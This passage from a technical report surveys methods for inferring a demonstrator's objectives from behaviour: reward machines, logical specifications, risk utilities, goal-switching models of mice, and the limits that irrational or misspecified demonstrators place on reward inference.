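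Shehab and colleagues therefore separate two histories only when the difference is too large to be chance. Suppose the demonstrator visited state $s$ after history $\sigma_j$ on $n_j$ occasions, and there are $|A|$ actions. The probability that the recorded frequencies differ from the true ones by more than $\epsilon$, added up over the actions, is at most

$$\big(2^{|A|}-2\big)\,e^{-n_j\epsilon^2/2}.$$

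They set $\epsilon$ to half the recorded difference between the two histories, and separate the histories if the two bounds sum to less than a limit the user chooses.

This takes a lot of data. With four actions, a recorded difference of 0.5 and a limit of 5%, the observer needs about 200 visits to the same cell after each of the two histories. For the two-letter demonstrator, about 140 demonstrations are enough to distinguish the situation after an A from the one after a B, if the recorded frequencies are close to the true ones. Distinguishing the start from the situation after a B takes about 3,200 demonstrations, because the choices there are more alike. With 1,000 demonstrations, the observer would probably settle for a machine with two nodes.

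Some pairs will still be wrong, and one wrong pair can make the whole logic problem insoluble or force an extra node. Shehab and colleagues therefore have the solver satisfy as many pairs as possible instead of all of them. In a test with a simulated robot arm, this version still found the smallest set of suitable machines when some pairs were wrong. However, the change weakens the rule for choosing the machine's size, because a single node now counts as a solution, though a poor one. Someone has to decide how many violated pairs justify adding another node.

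Missing data are harder to repair. A competent guard rarely enters D when she should be going to B, so the record will contain too few visits to D at that stage for the test to use. Histories that the observer cannot compare end up at the same node by default, so a short record tends to produce a machine with too little memory.

Topper, Velasquez and Atia, whose choice of noise level came up earlier, had taken a Bayesian route to the same problem in 2024. They treat each possible reward machine as a hypothesis and compute how probable it makes the demonstrations:

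$$P(\mathcal{R} \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(\mathcal{R}) \prod_i \pi_{\mathcal{R}}\big(a_i \mid s_i,\,\delta_u^*(u_0,\sigma_i)\big).$$

Here $P(\mathcal{R})$ is the prior plausibility of the machine $\mathcal{R}$, and $\pi_{\mathcal{R}}$ is the policy of a Boltzmann demonstrator who follows it. Each recorded action makes some machines more probable and others less so, so the method does not have to test whether two histories differ. This makes it better suited to small amounts of data.

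The search is difficult because there are so many possible machines. With four nodes, four events and two possible reward values, there are $8^{16}$, or about 280 trillion, and scoring each one requires working out how a demonstrator would behave under it. Topper and his co-authors search for the most probable machine with a version of simulated annealing, which makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck. Agents that used the inferred machines performed well, and the method compared favourably with one that can learn only all-or-nothing rewards.

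But the observer in these experiments already knew the size of the machine and the list of values that its rewards could take. The algorithm of Shehab and colleagues is designed to discover the size, and a short list of values removes much of the freedom that shaping would otherwise leave. More data also can't help the Bayesian method choose between machines that always lead to the same behaviour. Such machines make every record equally probable, so their relative probability stays the same as in the prior.

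### Tasks that one either completes or fails

A logical specification is a simpler way to describe an objective with memory. It is a rule that every trajectory either satisfies or violates, such as "visit A before B and never enter D". Marcell Vazquez-Chanlatte and co-authors infer such rules from demonstrations by searching a pool of candidates for the rule that makes the demonstrations most probable.

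In a deterministic environment the score has a neat form. Suppose a fraction $p$ of $n$ demonstrations satisfies the rule, and a fraction $q$ of all possible trajectories does. Under the maximum-entropy model, the rule improves the log-likelihood over random behaviour by

$$n\left[p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right].$$

A rule scores well if the demonstrations satisfy it far more often than random behaviour would. In the two-letter task, the ten demonstrations are eight AB, one AA and one BA. The rule "anything goes" scores 0 because random behaviour satisfies it just as often. "Never pick BB" scores only 2.9, although all ten demonstrations satisfy it, because three quarters of all possible pairs do too. "Pick one of each letter" scores 3.7, and "pick A and then B" scores 6.7. The demonstrations are therefore about 20 times as probable under "pick A and then B" as under "pick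 one of each letter".

*Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* extends the approach to random environments. Its algorithm stores the possible sequences of events in a compressed diagram, so the running time does not grow exponentially with the length of the task.

People can read specifications, and an engineer can join two of them with "and" without worrying about how the two tasks' rewards compare. The observer still has to limit the candidates, for example to formulas that follow a particular template, because many formulas will fit any small set of demonstrations.

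A rule can also only be satisfied or violated. If the observer settles on "pick A and then B", then AA, BA and BB all count as failures. The demonstrator minds BB more than the other two, but an observer who represents the objective as a single rule cannot learn this from any evidence.

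## Running totals and changing goals: evidence from people and animals

Many people take risks more readily when they already have money in hand. A reward machine could represent this with one node for every possible amount, but it is simpler to record the amount itself. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) do this in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, and tried their model on a small group of people. Neuroscientists studying mice have tried another kind of model, in which the animal's goal changes from time to time.

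### A gamble that looks better with €1,000 in hand

In Lazzati and Metelli's example, a person can take €50 for certain or a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. She arrives at this choice with either nothing or €1,000, depending on what she did earlier. Lazzati and Metelli expect most people to take the €50 if they have nothing and to gamble if they have €1,000. No memoryless policy can behave this way, because the state is the same in both cases.

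Their model separates the task from the person's attitude to risk. A reward $r$ describes the task, and a utility $U$, which is an increasing function of the total reward, describes the attitude. Over $H$ steps, the demonstrator chooses the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[U\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h,a_h)\Big)\Big].$$

Suppose a person values her running total according to a function $U$. If $U$ is a straight line, she cares only about the average total. If it is concave, she avoids risk, and if it is convex, she seeks it. For example, let $U$ be the square root of her total in euros, and let her choose between a safe €50 and a gamble that pays €150 half the time and nothing otherwise. If she starts with nothing, the safe option gives an average $U$ of 7.07 and the gamble 6.12, so she takes the safe option. If she already has €1,000, the values are 32.40 and 32.77, so she gambles.

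Some cautious people would make the same choices however much they had already earned. If their utility for total earnings $x$ is $U(x) = 1 - e^{-kx}$, money already earned shrinks the utility differences between all later outcomes by the same factor, so their preferences between options stay the same.

Lazzati and Metelli find the best policy by adding the running total $y$ to the state. Each step moves the agent from $(s,y)$ to $(s', y + r)$, and the agent receives only the utility of the final total. This makes the problem memoryless, so standard methods apply. But the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps. With four states, three actions and five steps, there can be up to $12^5 = 248{,}832$ totals. They therefore round the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. Rounding to the nearest 0.01 leaves at most 501 totals in this example.

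### Many utilities fit the same choices

Suppose an observer knows the reward and sees the person take the €50 when she has nothing and gamble when she has €1,000. The square root fits these choices, but so does the logarithm of one plus the total. The table shows what each predicts if the chance of winning then rises from 50% to 70%.

| Chance of €150 | Money in hand | Square root | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
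| 50% | €0 | Safe | Safe |
| 50% | €1,000 | Gamble | Gamble |
| 70% | €0 | Gamble | Safe |
| 70% | €1,000 | Gamble | Gamble |

Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utilities can fit a demonstrator's behaviour perfectly in one environment yet share no optimal policy once the transition probabilities or the rewards change. Even in the original environment, a policy can be almost optimal under one of these utilities and clearly suboptimal under the other, so an imitator who picks the wrong one may do badly. In an environment without chance, every increasing utility ranks the possible totals in the same order, so the choice of utility doesn't affect behaviour and an observer learns nothing about the demonstrator's attitude to risk.

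As with memoryless rewards, it helps to watch the same demonstrator in several environments. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with at least three states, two actions and two steps, only one utility fits if the observer knows all the optimal deterministic policies for every possible environment and reward. To see why this is enough, let $M$ be the largest possible total and set $U(0) = 0$. For any smaller total $y$, there is a probability $q$ at which the demonstrator is indifferent between getting $y$ for certain and getting $M$ with probability $q$ and otherwise nothing. Both choices are then optimal, and $U(y) = q\,U(M)$.

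A real observer sees only some of these bets, and each one gives an inequality. If the person refuses a 55% chance of €150 but accepts a 60% chance, then $U(50)$ is between 55% and 60% of $U(150)$. The square root gives 58%, which fits, but the logarithm gives 78%, so the observer can rule out the logarithm.

Lazzati and Metelli also provide two algorithms for limited data. One tests whether a proposed utility fits the demonstrations, and the other searches for a utility that does. The guarantee for the search requires about 16 times as many demonstrations each time the observer halves the permitted error.

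All of these results assume that the observer already knows the reward. That is reasonable for a game played for money, if the players care only about the money. It is much less reasonable for a nurse or a parent, because nobody has a list of what each step of their day is worth to them. If the observer doesn't know the reward, someone who takes €50 over an even chance of €150 may dislike risk, or may be indifferent to it but have little use for anything beyond the first €50. It would help to watch whether their choices change as their total grows, because someone who is indifferent to risk and has a memoryless reward has no reason to change. Lazzati and Metelli call learning both the reward and the utility the most interesting and challenging version of the problem, and leave it open.

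### Fifteen people and a five-step problem

To test whether people's choices depend on past reward, Lazzati and Metelli gave a small problem to 15 members of a lab. It has four levels, Low, Medium, High and Top, with higher levels paying more. A player starts at Medium and makes five moves. One action keeps her where she is, another has a one-in-three chance of moving her up, and a third has a one-in-five chance of dropping her a level. The participants knew all the payments and probabilities. They said what they would do at each level and step for different running totals.

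Ten of the 15 participants gave answers that depended on the running total. If the 15 had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such people in the population would be 38% to 88%. But they were colleagues in a lab, so even this wide range does not apply to people in general. The questions spelled out the running totals, which may have encouraged participants to treat them as relevant. A single careless answer could also make someone's policy look history-dependent.

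The study is therefore decent evidence that some people would let past winnings affect their choices, and a memoryless model would misdescribe those people. We can learn little from it about how common such people are, or what they would do with real money at stake. It also does not show that a utility of the total explains their choices, because a person who feels lucky after a good run would also take more risks as her total rose, even if her attitude to money had not changed.

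The answers also did little to narrow down each person's utility. Lazzati and Metelli's search algorithm worked fastest on the answers when it took very large steps. They think this is because a great many utilities fit behaviour from a single environment.

### Goals that switch

Running totals suit money better than thirst, because thirst goes away after a drink and later returns. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, model an animal that is always in one of a few hidden modes, such as looking for water or heading home. Each mode $z$ has its own reward and policy $\pi_z$. The chance of moving to another mode depends on the current mode and the animal's location. The mode changes at random, so the observer can only estimate it, whereas in a reward machine events determine the next node.

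The model, called SWIRL, also allows the reward within a mode to depend on the last few places the animal visited. With a history of two places, the probability of a record is proportional to

$$\sum_{z_1,\dots,z_T} p(z_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_{z_t}(a_t \mid s_t,s_{t-1})\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}P(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,s_t).$$

The sum covers every possible sequence of modes. The fitting algorithm alternates between estimating the modes and improving the rewards. Suppose a mouse turns towards the water at a junction, which it would do 90% of the time in the water mode and 20% of the time in the home mode. If the two modes seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of the water mode rises to 82%. The algorithm also uses what the mouse does before and after the turn to estimate the mode. It then adjusts each mode's reward, giving more weight to the steps that probably belong to that mode.

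Ke and colleagues first tested SWIRL on a simulated agent that alternated between going home and visiting a water port. The port gave water only once per visit, so the agent was rewarded for arriving or leaving. The reward therefore depended on its previous location as well as its current one. Only the full version of SWIRL, with location-dependent switching and a history of two locations, recovered the rewards accurately.

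### Thirsty mice in a labyrinth

The main animal data come from *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Ten thirsty mice moved freely for seven hours through a dark labyrinth with 127 nodes. One end node had a port that gave water at most once every 90 seconds.

In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023), Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues had already fitted a simpler switching model to 200 short trajectories from these mice. They found two goals, which they named "thirsty" and "tired". Their model predicted held-out behaviour better than an earlier one in which goals change smoothly, and they concluded that animals' intentions change in steps. But in a simulated test, their method beat the smooth one even when both had one fixed goal, so part of its advantage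 may come from a better way of fitting rewards.

Ke and colleagues used 238 much longer trajectories of 500 steps each, and held back a fifth of them for testing. SWIRL found modes for water, home and exploration without being given the locations of the water or the entrance. Its predictions improved when switching between modes could depend on location, and again when rewards could depend on the previous place. They improved further with histories of three and four places, although the estimated modes hardly changed.

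Long histories take a lot of computation, because even two places give $127^2 = 16{,}129$ combinations. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) instead uses a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of the trajectory and outputs a probability for each goal. On the same 238 trajectories, the network's average log-likelihood per step was −0.65, versus −0.73 for SWIRL. It typically gave a probability of 52% to the action the mouse took, compared with 48% for SWIRL.

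This comparison may overstate the newer model's advantage. At each step, the network's input includes the mouse's action at that step. Suppose a mouse turns left or right at random and the model has one goal for each direction. If the network receives the turn before it assigns the goal, the model can score 100%, although no real prediction could beat 50%. If the held-out scores use the same input, some of the gain comes from including the action being predicted in the input.

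Using a longer history does not always improve predictions. Ke and colleagues also studied mice wandering in an empty arena, using 159 sequences of movements such as grooming, sniffing and running. Rewards that depended on the previous movement made predictions worse. They suspect this is partly because they had merged repeated movements, which distorts the timing. But they also read the result as evidence that the behaviour does not depend on a longer history.

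Researchers also disagree about whether the mice switch at all. In *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, several members of the SWIRL team model behaviour as a continuous mixture of reusable components and argue that sharp boundaries between behaviours are often artificial (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2025). Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, allow both possibilities. They inferred a small set of switching objectives in mice hunting crickets, and gradually changing rewards in mice learning a labyrinth with cues. Their models predicted held-out actions and generated long stretches of behaviour that reproduced key features of the animals' performance. Generating long stretches is harder than predicting one step at a time because small errors can accumulate.

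### Are these the animals' own goals?

A model can predict behaviour well without getting the goals right. Sheng and colleagues report that a variant of their model predicted about as well as the main one but gave less interpretable reward maps. They also tested their method on a simulated agent that had two known goals and became more likely to give up as it ran into more barriers. Their method predicted the agent's behaviour best, but for one of the goals, a method with a single fixed reward came closer to the true values, with an error of 2.06 against 2.40.

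The number of goals also depends partly on the researcher. In the labyrinth, Sheng and colleagues' model gave the mouse's action a typical probability of 42% with one goal, 52% with three and 59% with six. They chose three because the task has two obvious destinations, exploration accounts for most of the rest, and SWIRL had also used three. Zhu and colleagues had chosen two for the same mice, using a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters.

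In the empty arena, SWIRL predicted behaviour better than models that switch between modes but have no rewards, and Ke and colleagues conclude that learning rewards helps explain behaviour. But their reward could depend on both the current movement and the next one. Cao and colleagues' formula implies that such a reward can reproduce any policy that gives every action some probability, including a pure habit. Both kinds of model can therefore describe the same behaviour within each mode, so the difference in scores probably reflects how well they learn from limited data.

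A new mode does not necessarily mean a new goal. Sheng and colleagues applied their method to recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control, and found four "intentions": approaching or leaving an object, grasping, carrying and idling. Someone moving a spoon to a plate goes through most of these while pursuing the same goal.

A mouse's thirst might likewise be part of one lasting objective rather than a changing goal. The two differ in whether the animal plans ahead. In SWIRL, each mode's policy is optimal for that mode's reward alone, as if the mode would last forever. Suppose a woman who has just eaten goes to the supermarket because she will be hungry tomorrow. A switching model can explain her trip only if the reward for her "not hungry" mode includes going to the supermarket.

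An animal's knowledge can also be mistaken for its preferences, as with the guard and the locked door. In its exploration mode, SWIRL assigns a mouse already at the port a reward of 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ke and colleagues point out that this fits the port's 90-second delay. But then the mouse may leave only because it knows the port is empty. An experimenter could test this by letting the port run continuously and seeing whether the mouse still leaves straight away once it has learned about the change.

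Learning causes similar confusion. Zhu and colleagues also studied nine mice choosing between two spouts, only one of which gave water. Once a mouse had learned which one, the experimenters swapped them. Their model predicted best when its state included the mouse's last three choices and their outcomes. They settled on three intentions, which they called exploitation, disengagement and exploration. In the exploration mode, the mouse switched spouts whether or not it had just received water.

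A mouse that always wants water can show the same kind of dependence on history. Suppose it estimates the chance of water as 0.8 at the left spout and 0.2 at the right, and halves its estimate for a spout after each dry visit. After three dry visits to the left, that estimate is 0.1, so the mouse goes right. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) fits learning models to 64 sessions of this task from nine mice. Zhu and colleagues also used a learning model as a baseline, and found that models with several intentions predicted much better than models with one. However, a more complicated learning rule might do as well. Geadah and Pillow (2025) warn in *Inferring single-animal learning objectives in mice decision-making* that theories of ideal learning often don't match the suboptimal ways animals learn.

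The same difficulty arises with people. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for hidden intentions in repeated public goods games, in which players decide how much to pay into a common pot. A player who starts to pay less may have become more selfish, or may have learned that the others pay very little.

Measurements that weren't used to fit the rewards can help with some of these problems. In the empty arena, researchers had also recorded dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's response to reward. SWIRL's rewards correlated with dopamine at between 0.04 and 0.48, depending on the mode, so they account for at most about 23% of its variation. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found a correlation in data from this experiment, using rewards that vary at random with a skewed distribution. Earlier findings about dopamine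 had suggested the skew, so this correlation is not a fully independent check on the rewards.

The most persuasive evidence comes from changing what the animals need. Zhu and colleagues fitted their model separately to a second group of mice that explored the same labyrinth but were not short of water. The "tired" goal appeared again, but "exploring" replaced "thirsty". This is to be expected if thirst drove the first group to the port, and would be a strange coincidence if those trips were only a habit. The result supports the broad label "thirsty" much better than it does any particular number in the reward map.

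## When the demonstrator does not behave as assumed

So far this report has mostly assumed that the observer has the right model of the demonstrator's behaviour. Even with perfect data, some ambiguity about the objective remained, but theorems describe it exactly. Nobody has the right model of human behaviour. People's mistakes are often systematic, so more data will not average them out.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. Most of us would say that she underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier. If we model all mistakes as random noise, we cannot distinguish this explanation from the opposite one, in which she overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

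### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split behaviour into two unknowns, a reward $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner, which contains all of the demonstrator's skill, biases and mistakes, is a rule that turns a reward into a policy, so the demonstrator's policy is $\pi = p(R)$. Exact optimality, Boltzmann choice and maximum causal entropy are examples of planners. They ask what an observer who knows $\pi$ perfectly can infer about $p$ and $R$.

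The observer cannot rule out any reward $R$, because a planner $p$ that ignores the reward and always returns the demonstrator's policy $\pi$ satisfies $p(R) = \pi$ for every $R$. Suppose the demonstrator is a strong chess player. The table shows the obvious explanation of the player's moves and four others that predict exactly the same moves.

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the player |
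|---|---|---|
| Searches well for moves that serve the reward | Winning | She wants to win and is good at it |
| Indifferent: returns her policy whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move she would make, 0 for the rest | She wants to make exactly these moves |
| Greedy, reversed: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move she would make, 0 for the rest | She always does what she hates most |
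| Good search, reversed: works against whatever reward it gets | Losing | She wants to lose and is terrible at it |

The greedy planner's reward is the universal cost from the discussion of history dependence, with the sign reversed and a constant added. The other pairs are new because they drop the assumption that the demonstrator is trying to do well. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the state can include the whole history, so their theorem also covers rewards that depend on history.

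When the planner was known, watching the demonstrator in a second environment was often enough to identify her objective. It may not help here, because the indifferent planner can also return whatever she does in the second environment.

An assistant that acts for the player without knowing her reward can do very badly, because it cannot tell from her behaviour whether her reward is $R$ or $-R$. Let $J(\pi')$ be the expected total reward of the assistant's policy $\pi'$ under $R$. The assistant falls short of the best possible result by $\max J - J(\pi')$ if her reward is $R$, and by $J(\pi') - \min J$ if it is $-R$. These two shortfalls add up to the whole range from best to worst, so one of them is at least half of it.

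### Why simplicity does not settle it

Most of these explanations seem implausible, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations will not rule them out. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

Suppose the shortest program for the player's policy takes a million bits. Running the planner on the reward takes one more instruction and gives the policy for any pair that fits, so no such pair can be much shorter than a million bits. The three degenerate pairs (the indifferent planner and the two greedy ones) each add only a few lines of code to the policy, so they are among the simplest pairs that fit. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only two minus signs, so the hypothesis that the player wants to lose and is terrible at losing is about as simple as the truth.

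This assumes a reasonable programming language, because one could design a language in which the true pair is a single symbol. With that assumption, I see no gap in the argument for the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, but the evidence for this is weaker. Experimenters have found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affect what they will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of human values would have to specify how much of each price is bias. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and some change their minds about what is rational when challenged. The conjecture may be wrong, but simplicity would still fail to pick the right pair if the sensible and degenerate pairs were equally complex.

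As noted earlier, "losing is bad", together with a search program, is a very short description of thousands of chess games. That such a short description exists shows that the program is present in the moves, which have a structure that random moves lack. But it does not show which part of the program the player cares about, because we could count the whole program, search and objective together, as the planner and set the reward to zero, with almost no change in length.

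Armstrong and Mindermann also considered ways to exclude the degenerate pairs. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones does not exclude them. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex does, but it allows mixtures, such as a player who is indifferent in half of all positions and greedy in the rest.

### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

People constantly judge each other's motives and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions that we did not get from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives some examples. One is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Another is that moral values matter more than tastes. We might also want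 to remove a person's unconscious prejudices before calling the rest her values. Many of these assumptions are so obvious that a programmer could build them in without noticing, and nobody could write out the full list.

A much weaker assumption can be useful. The 2026 method of Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues needs no theory of bias, because it assumes a limit on each demonstrator's shortfall, whatever the cause. But this limit is itself a normative assumption about how well people serve their own values.

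Another option is to examine the demonstrator's internal workings. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a full house at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but either could lead her to call. If Alice were a program, her code might show whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. But someone reading the code would have to know that a variable called "probability of winning" actually represents that probability, and a human brain has no named variables.

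Once the observer knows how a demonstrator errs, the errors can be informative. *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a hole. A rational agent keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its behaviour doesn't show which one it prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. An observer who knows about the optimism learns which reward the person prefers, while one who assumes rationality has to find another explanation for the walk towards the hole.

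### Learning the demonstrator's mistakes

One could train a neural network to represent the demonstrator's planner instead of writing down its biases. Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated demonstrators in small grid worlds with seven rewarded or penalised squares. They used six types of demonstrator: optimal, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, and two kinds of hyperbolic discounter. They simulated each type with and without random noise, for a total of twelve demonstrators.

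Because of the theorem above, the network needed a further assumption. In one version, the observer knew the reward for 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks, learned the planner from those, and used that planner to infer the other 1,000 rewards. In another, the observer knew no rewards, but started with a network trained to plan optimally, then adjusted the planner and rewards together. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an optimal agent collected when it optimized the inferred reward. Each figure is an average over six demonstrators.

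| Planner that the observer used | Demonstrators without noise | Demonstrators with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network, assumed optimal | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assumed Boltzmann | 75% | 85% |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network, learned from an optimal start | 87% | 86% |
| Network, learned from no particular start | 3% | 3% |
| Exact calculation, assumed optimal | 96% | 48% |

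The theorem explains the 3%, because without known rewards or an optimal start, nothing prevents the network from settling on a wrong pair of planner and reward.

Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the planner helps, but that the benefit is much smaller than the loss from planning with a network instead of an exact calculation. That is right for demonstrators without noise, but their results for noisy ones support learning more strongly than their conclusion suggests. The exact calculation scored below 10% on two of the six noisy demonstrators, and both sensibly trained networks did far better overall. An exact planner that allowed for noise might have beaten them all, but the comparison did not include one. The networks were also limited by what was available in 2019. Better ones would narrow the gap, but the method would still need either known rewards or an assumption that the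 demonstrator is competent.

More worryingly, the same experiments show that choosing a method by how well it predicts the demonstrator can mean choosing one that infers an almost worthless reward. Shah and colleagues moved the walls, kept the rewards in place, and measured how often each method predicted the demonstrator's next action. For the optimal demonstrator, the network with no particular initialization was the most accurate, at 72%, but its inferred reward was almost worthless. The exact calculation was only 26% accurate, though its inferred reward was worth 98% of the maximum. Accuracy is a harsh measure here because several actions are often equally good.

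### More data and more computation

Christiano argued in 2015 that we should expect this. He imagines an observer who has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and who must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He calls this the "easy" goal inference problem and thinks it is wide open.

Christiano argues that accuracy stops being a guide when a machine has to act better on a person's behalf than she can herself. A perfectly accurate model of her reproduces everything she does, including her mistakes. To know which parts of her behaviour to drop, the machine also needs a model of her errors, and predicting her behaviour accurately doesn't show that this error model is right. Christiano doubts that writing one down is any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour. He also thinks that progress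 in cognitive science is more likely to show that the question of how to model errors was badly defined than to answer it.

He accepts that simple error models are good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but says they probably fail for tasks such as designing a city or running a company. This seems right to me. Almost anyone would call a wrong turning a mistake, but a mayor who spends the budget on a stadium may be biased or misinformed, or may simply value football.

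### What a wrong model concludes

Steinhardt and Evans collected cases in which a slightly wrong model leads to a badly wrong inference. Some cases concern what the person knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes she knew this infers that she likes walking. If someone keeps forgetting his passwords, the observer infers that he likes resetting them. Other cases concern what counts as an action. If a pilot hits back by reflex when somebody attacks him, having software label the blow as a choice means taking a side in a philosophical dispute before the inference starts.

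Inferring an objective from someone who procrastinates can produce a confident wrong answer. Suppose writing a paper takes Alice 1 unit of effort and is worth 5 to her later. She counts everything after today at half its value. Writing today takes 1 unit, while writing tomorrow seems to take only 0.5, so she puts it off every day until the last. She then has to choose between 2.5 units of benefit for 1 of effort and nothing, so she writes it.

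Steinhardt and Evans simulated Alice, who had nine days to write a paper, and inferred her preferences with a model that assumed she chose optimally with some noise. An optimal agent would write the paper immediately or never, so after she had waited six days, the model assigned a very high probability to her not thinking the paper worth the effort. When she finished on the last day, the estimate returned to roughly where it had begun, because the model now attributed all her behavior to noise. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring.

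Long plans are also hard because small errors about how someone plans can favor the wrong objective. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of her actions. A model that includes the goal could reach 100%, but a few small errors about how she plans would put it below 99%, and the wrong model would fit her actions better. The wrong model would then predict that she continues the boring task even after somebody shows her a shortcut to the goal.

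Most available records are also short. Internet companies hold brief records of many people, and where they follow one person for years, they see only what she does online. The data include her evenings with the course notes but probably not the exam and the job that followed, so an observer might well conclude that she reads about contract law for fun. If her objective depends on history, the record may also start too late to include the event that explains her later behavior.

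Companies that optimise for clicks make a similar mistake on a large scale. Gorman and Armstrong describe a study of a real system in which some clicks came from users who could not find what they wanted, so more clicks meant a worse service. They also simulated a system that recommends one video a day. Half of each video's ten features matched what users enjoy, and half were tricks such as cliff-hangers. A system that knew everything about its users and tried to maximise viewing got them to finish 77% of the videos, but left them worse off than if they had done something else (−2.4 on a scale where the alternative is 0). A system that chose the video they would like best got them to finish only 46%, but left them better off (about 3 on the same scale). Gorman and Armstrong chose the scale, so the sizes mean little, but an observer who took finishing a video as a sign of preference would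 judge the harmful system to be the better one.

### Measuring how wrong a reward is

These cases show that errors can be serious, but they don't show how large an error in the model of the demonstrator a method can tolerate. Measuring this requires a distance between rewards. The ordinary distance between two lists of numbers is unsuitable, because multiplying a reward by 1,000 moves it far without changing how it ranks policies, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

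Skalse and Abate therefore remove the irrelevant differences first. From every family of rewards that differ only by potential shaping, or by moving reward between possible next states without changing its average, they take the smallest member, $c(R)$. They then divide by its length, so that scale does not matter, and take half the ordinary distance:

$$d(R_1,R_2) = \frac12\left\lVert \frac{c(R_1)}{\lVert c(R_1)\rVert} - \frac{c(R_2)}{\lVert c(R_2)\rVert}\right\rVert .$$

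If $c(R)$ is zero, it stays unchanged. The distance lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 for a reward and its negative, unless all policies are equally good under that reward.

Skalse and Abate prove that this distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss from using $R_2$ in place of $R_1$. Suppose someone switches from policy $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ because $R_2$ ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high. Measured by $R_1$, the loss is at most a constant times $d(R_1,R_2)$ times the range between the best and worst policies. Some such switch always loses at least a smaller constant times the same product. So the worst-case loss is small relative to that range if and only if the distance is small.

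Let $f$ be the observer's behavioural model and $g$ the demonstrator's true way of turning rewards into behaviour. If the demonstrator's reward is $R_2$, the observer sees $g(R_2)$ and finds a reward $R_1$ with $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$. Skalse and Abate call $f$ robust to $g$, with tolerance $\epsilon$, if every such pair satisfies $d(R_1,R_2) \le \epsilon$. They also require that $f$ can produce any behaviour that $g$ can, and that the same tolerance would hold if the demonstrator did behave according to $f$.

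### Errors that do little harm

Assuming the wrong noise level for the demonstrator is harmless if the true level is the same in every state, because the error changes only the scale of the inferred reward, which the distance ignores. If the demonstrator is more careful in some states than in others, the error can change more than the scale and therefore affect the distance.

Boltzmann choice also tolerates many other mistakes if the observer only wants the best policy. Under that model, the most frequent action in each state is the best one. So if the demonstrator takes the best action most often in every state, and every other action at least occasionally, the observer recovers a reward with the right best policy, whatever the pattern of errors, though she may rank the other policies wrongly. Maximum causal entropy gives no such guarantee, because it assumes a demonstrator who also values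 keeping many good options open. That demonstrator's most frequent action need not be the best one for an agent that never errs.

### Two percentage points

Small errors in the action probabilities can lead to the worst possible inference, a reversed preference. Suppose a woman chooses every day between two cafés, A and B, with $\alpha = 1$, and her reward alone would lead her to pick A 51% of the time. A is then worth $\log(0.51/0.49) = 0.04$ more than B. But a slight habit of turning right at the corner, which the model leaves out, means she picks A only 49% of the time. The observer therefore concludes that B is worth 0.04 more than A.

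After $c$ removes the average and the division removes the scale, the true reward is $(0.71, -0.71)$ and the inferred one is $(-0.71, 0.71)$. The ordinary distance between them is 2, so $d = 1$, the maximum. An agent that maximises the inferred reward goes to B every day, which is the worst outcome for the demonstrator. More data make the observer more confident in the wrong reward. With 40,000 recorded choices, 49% is four standard errors below one half.

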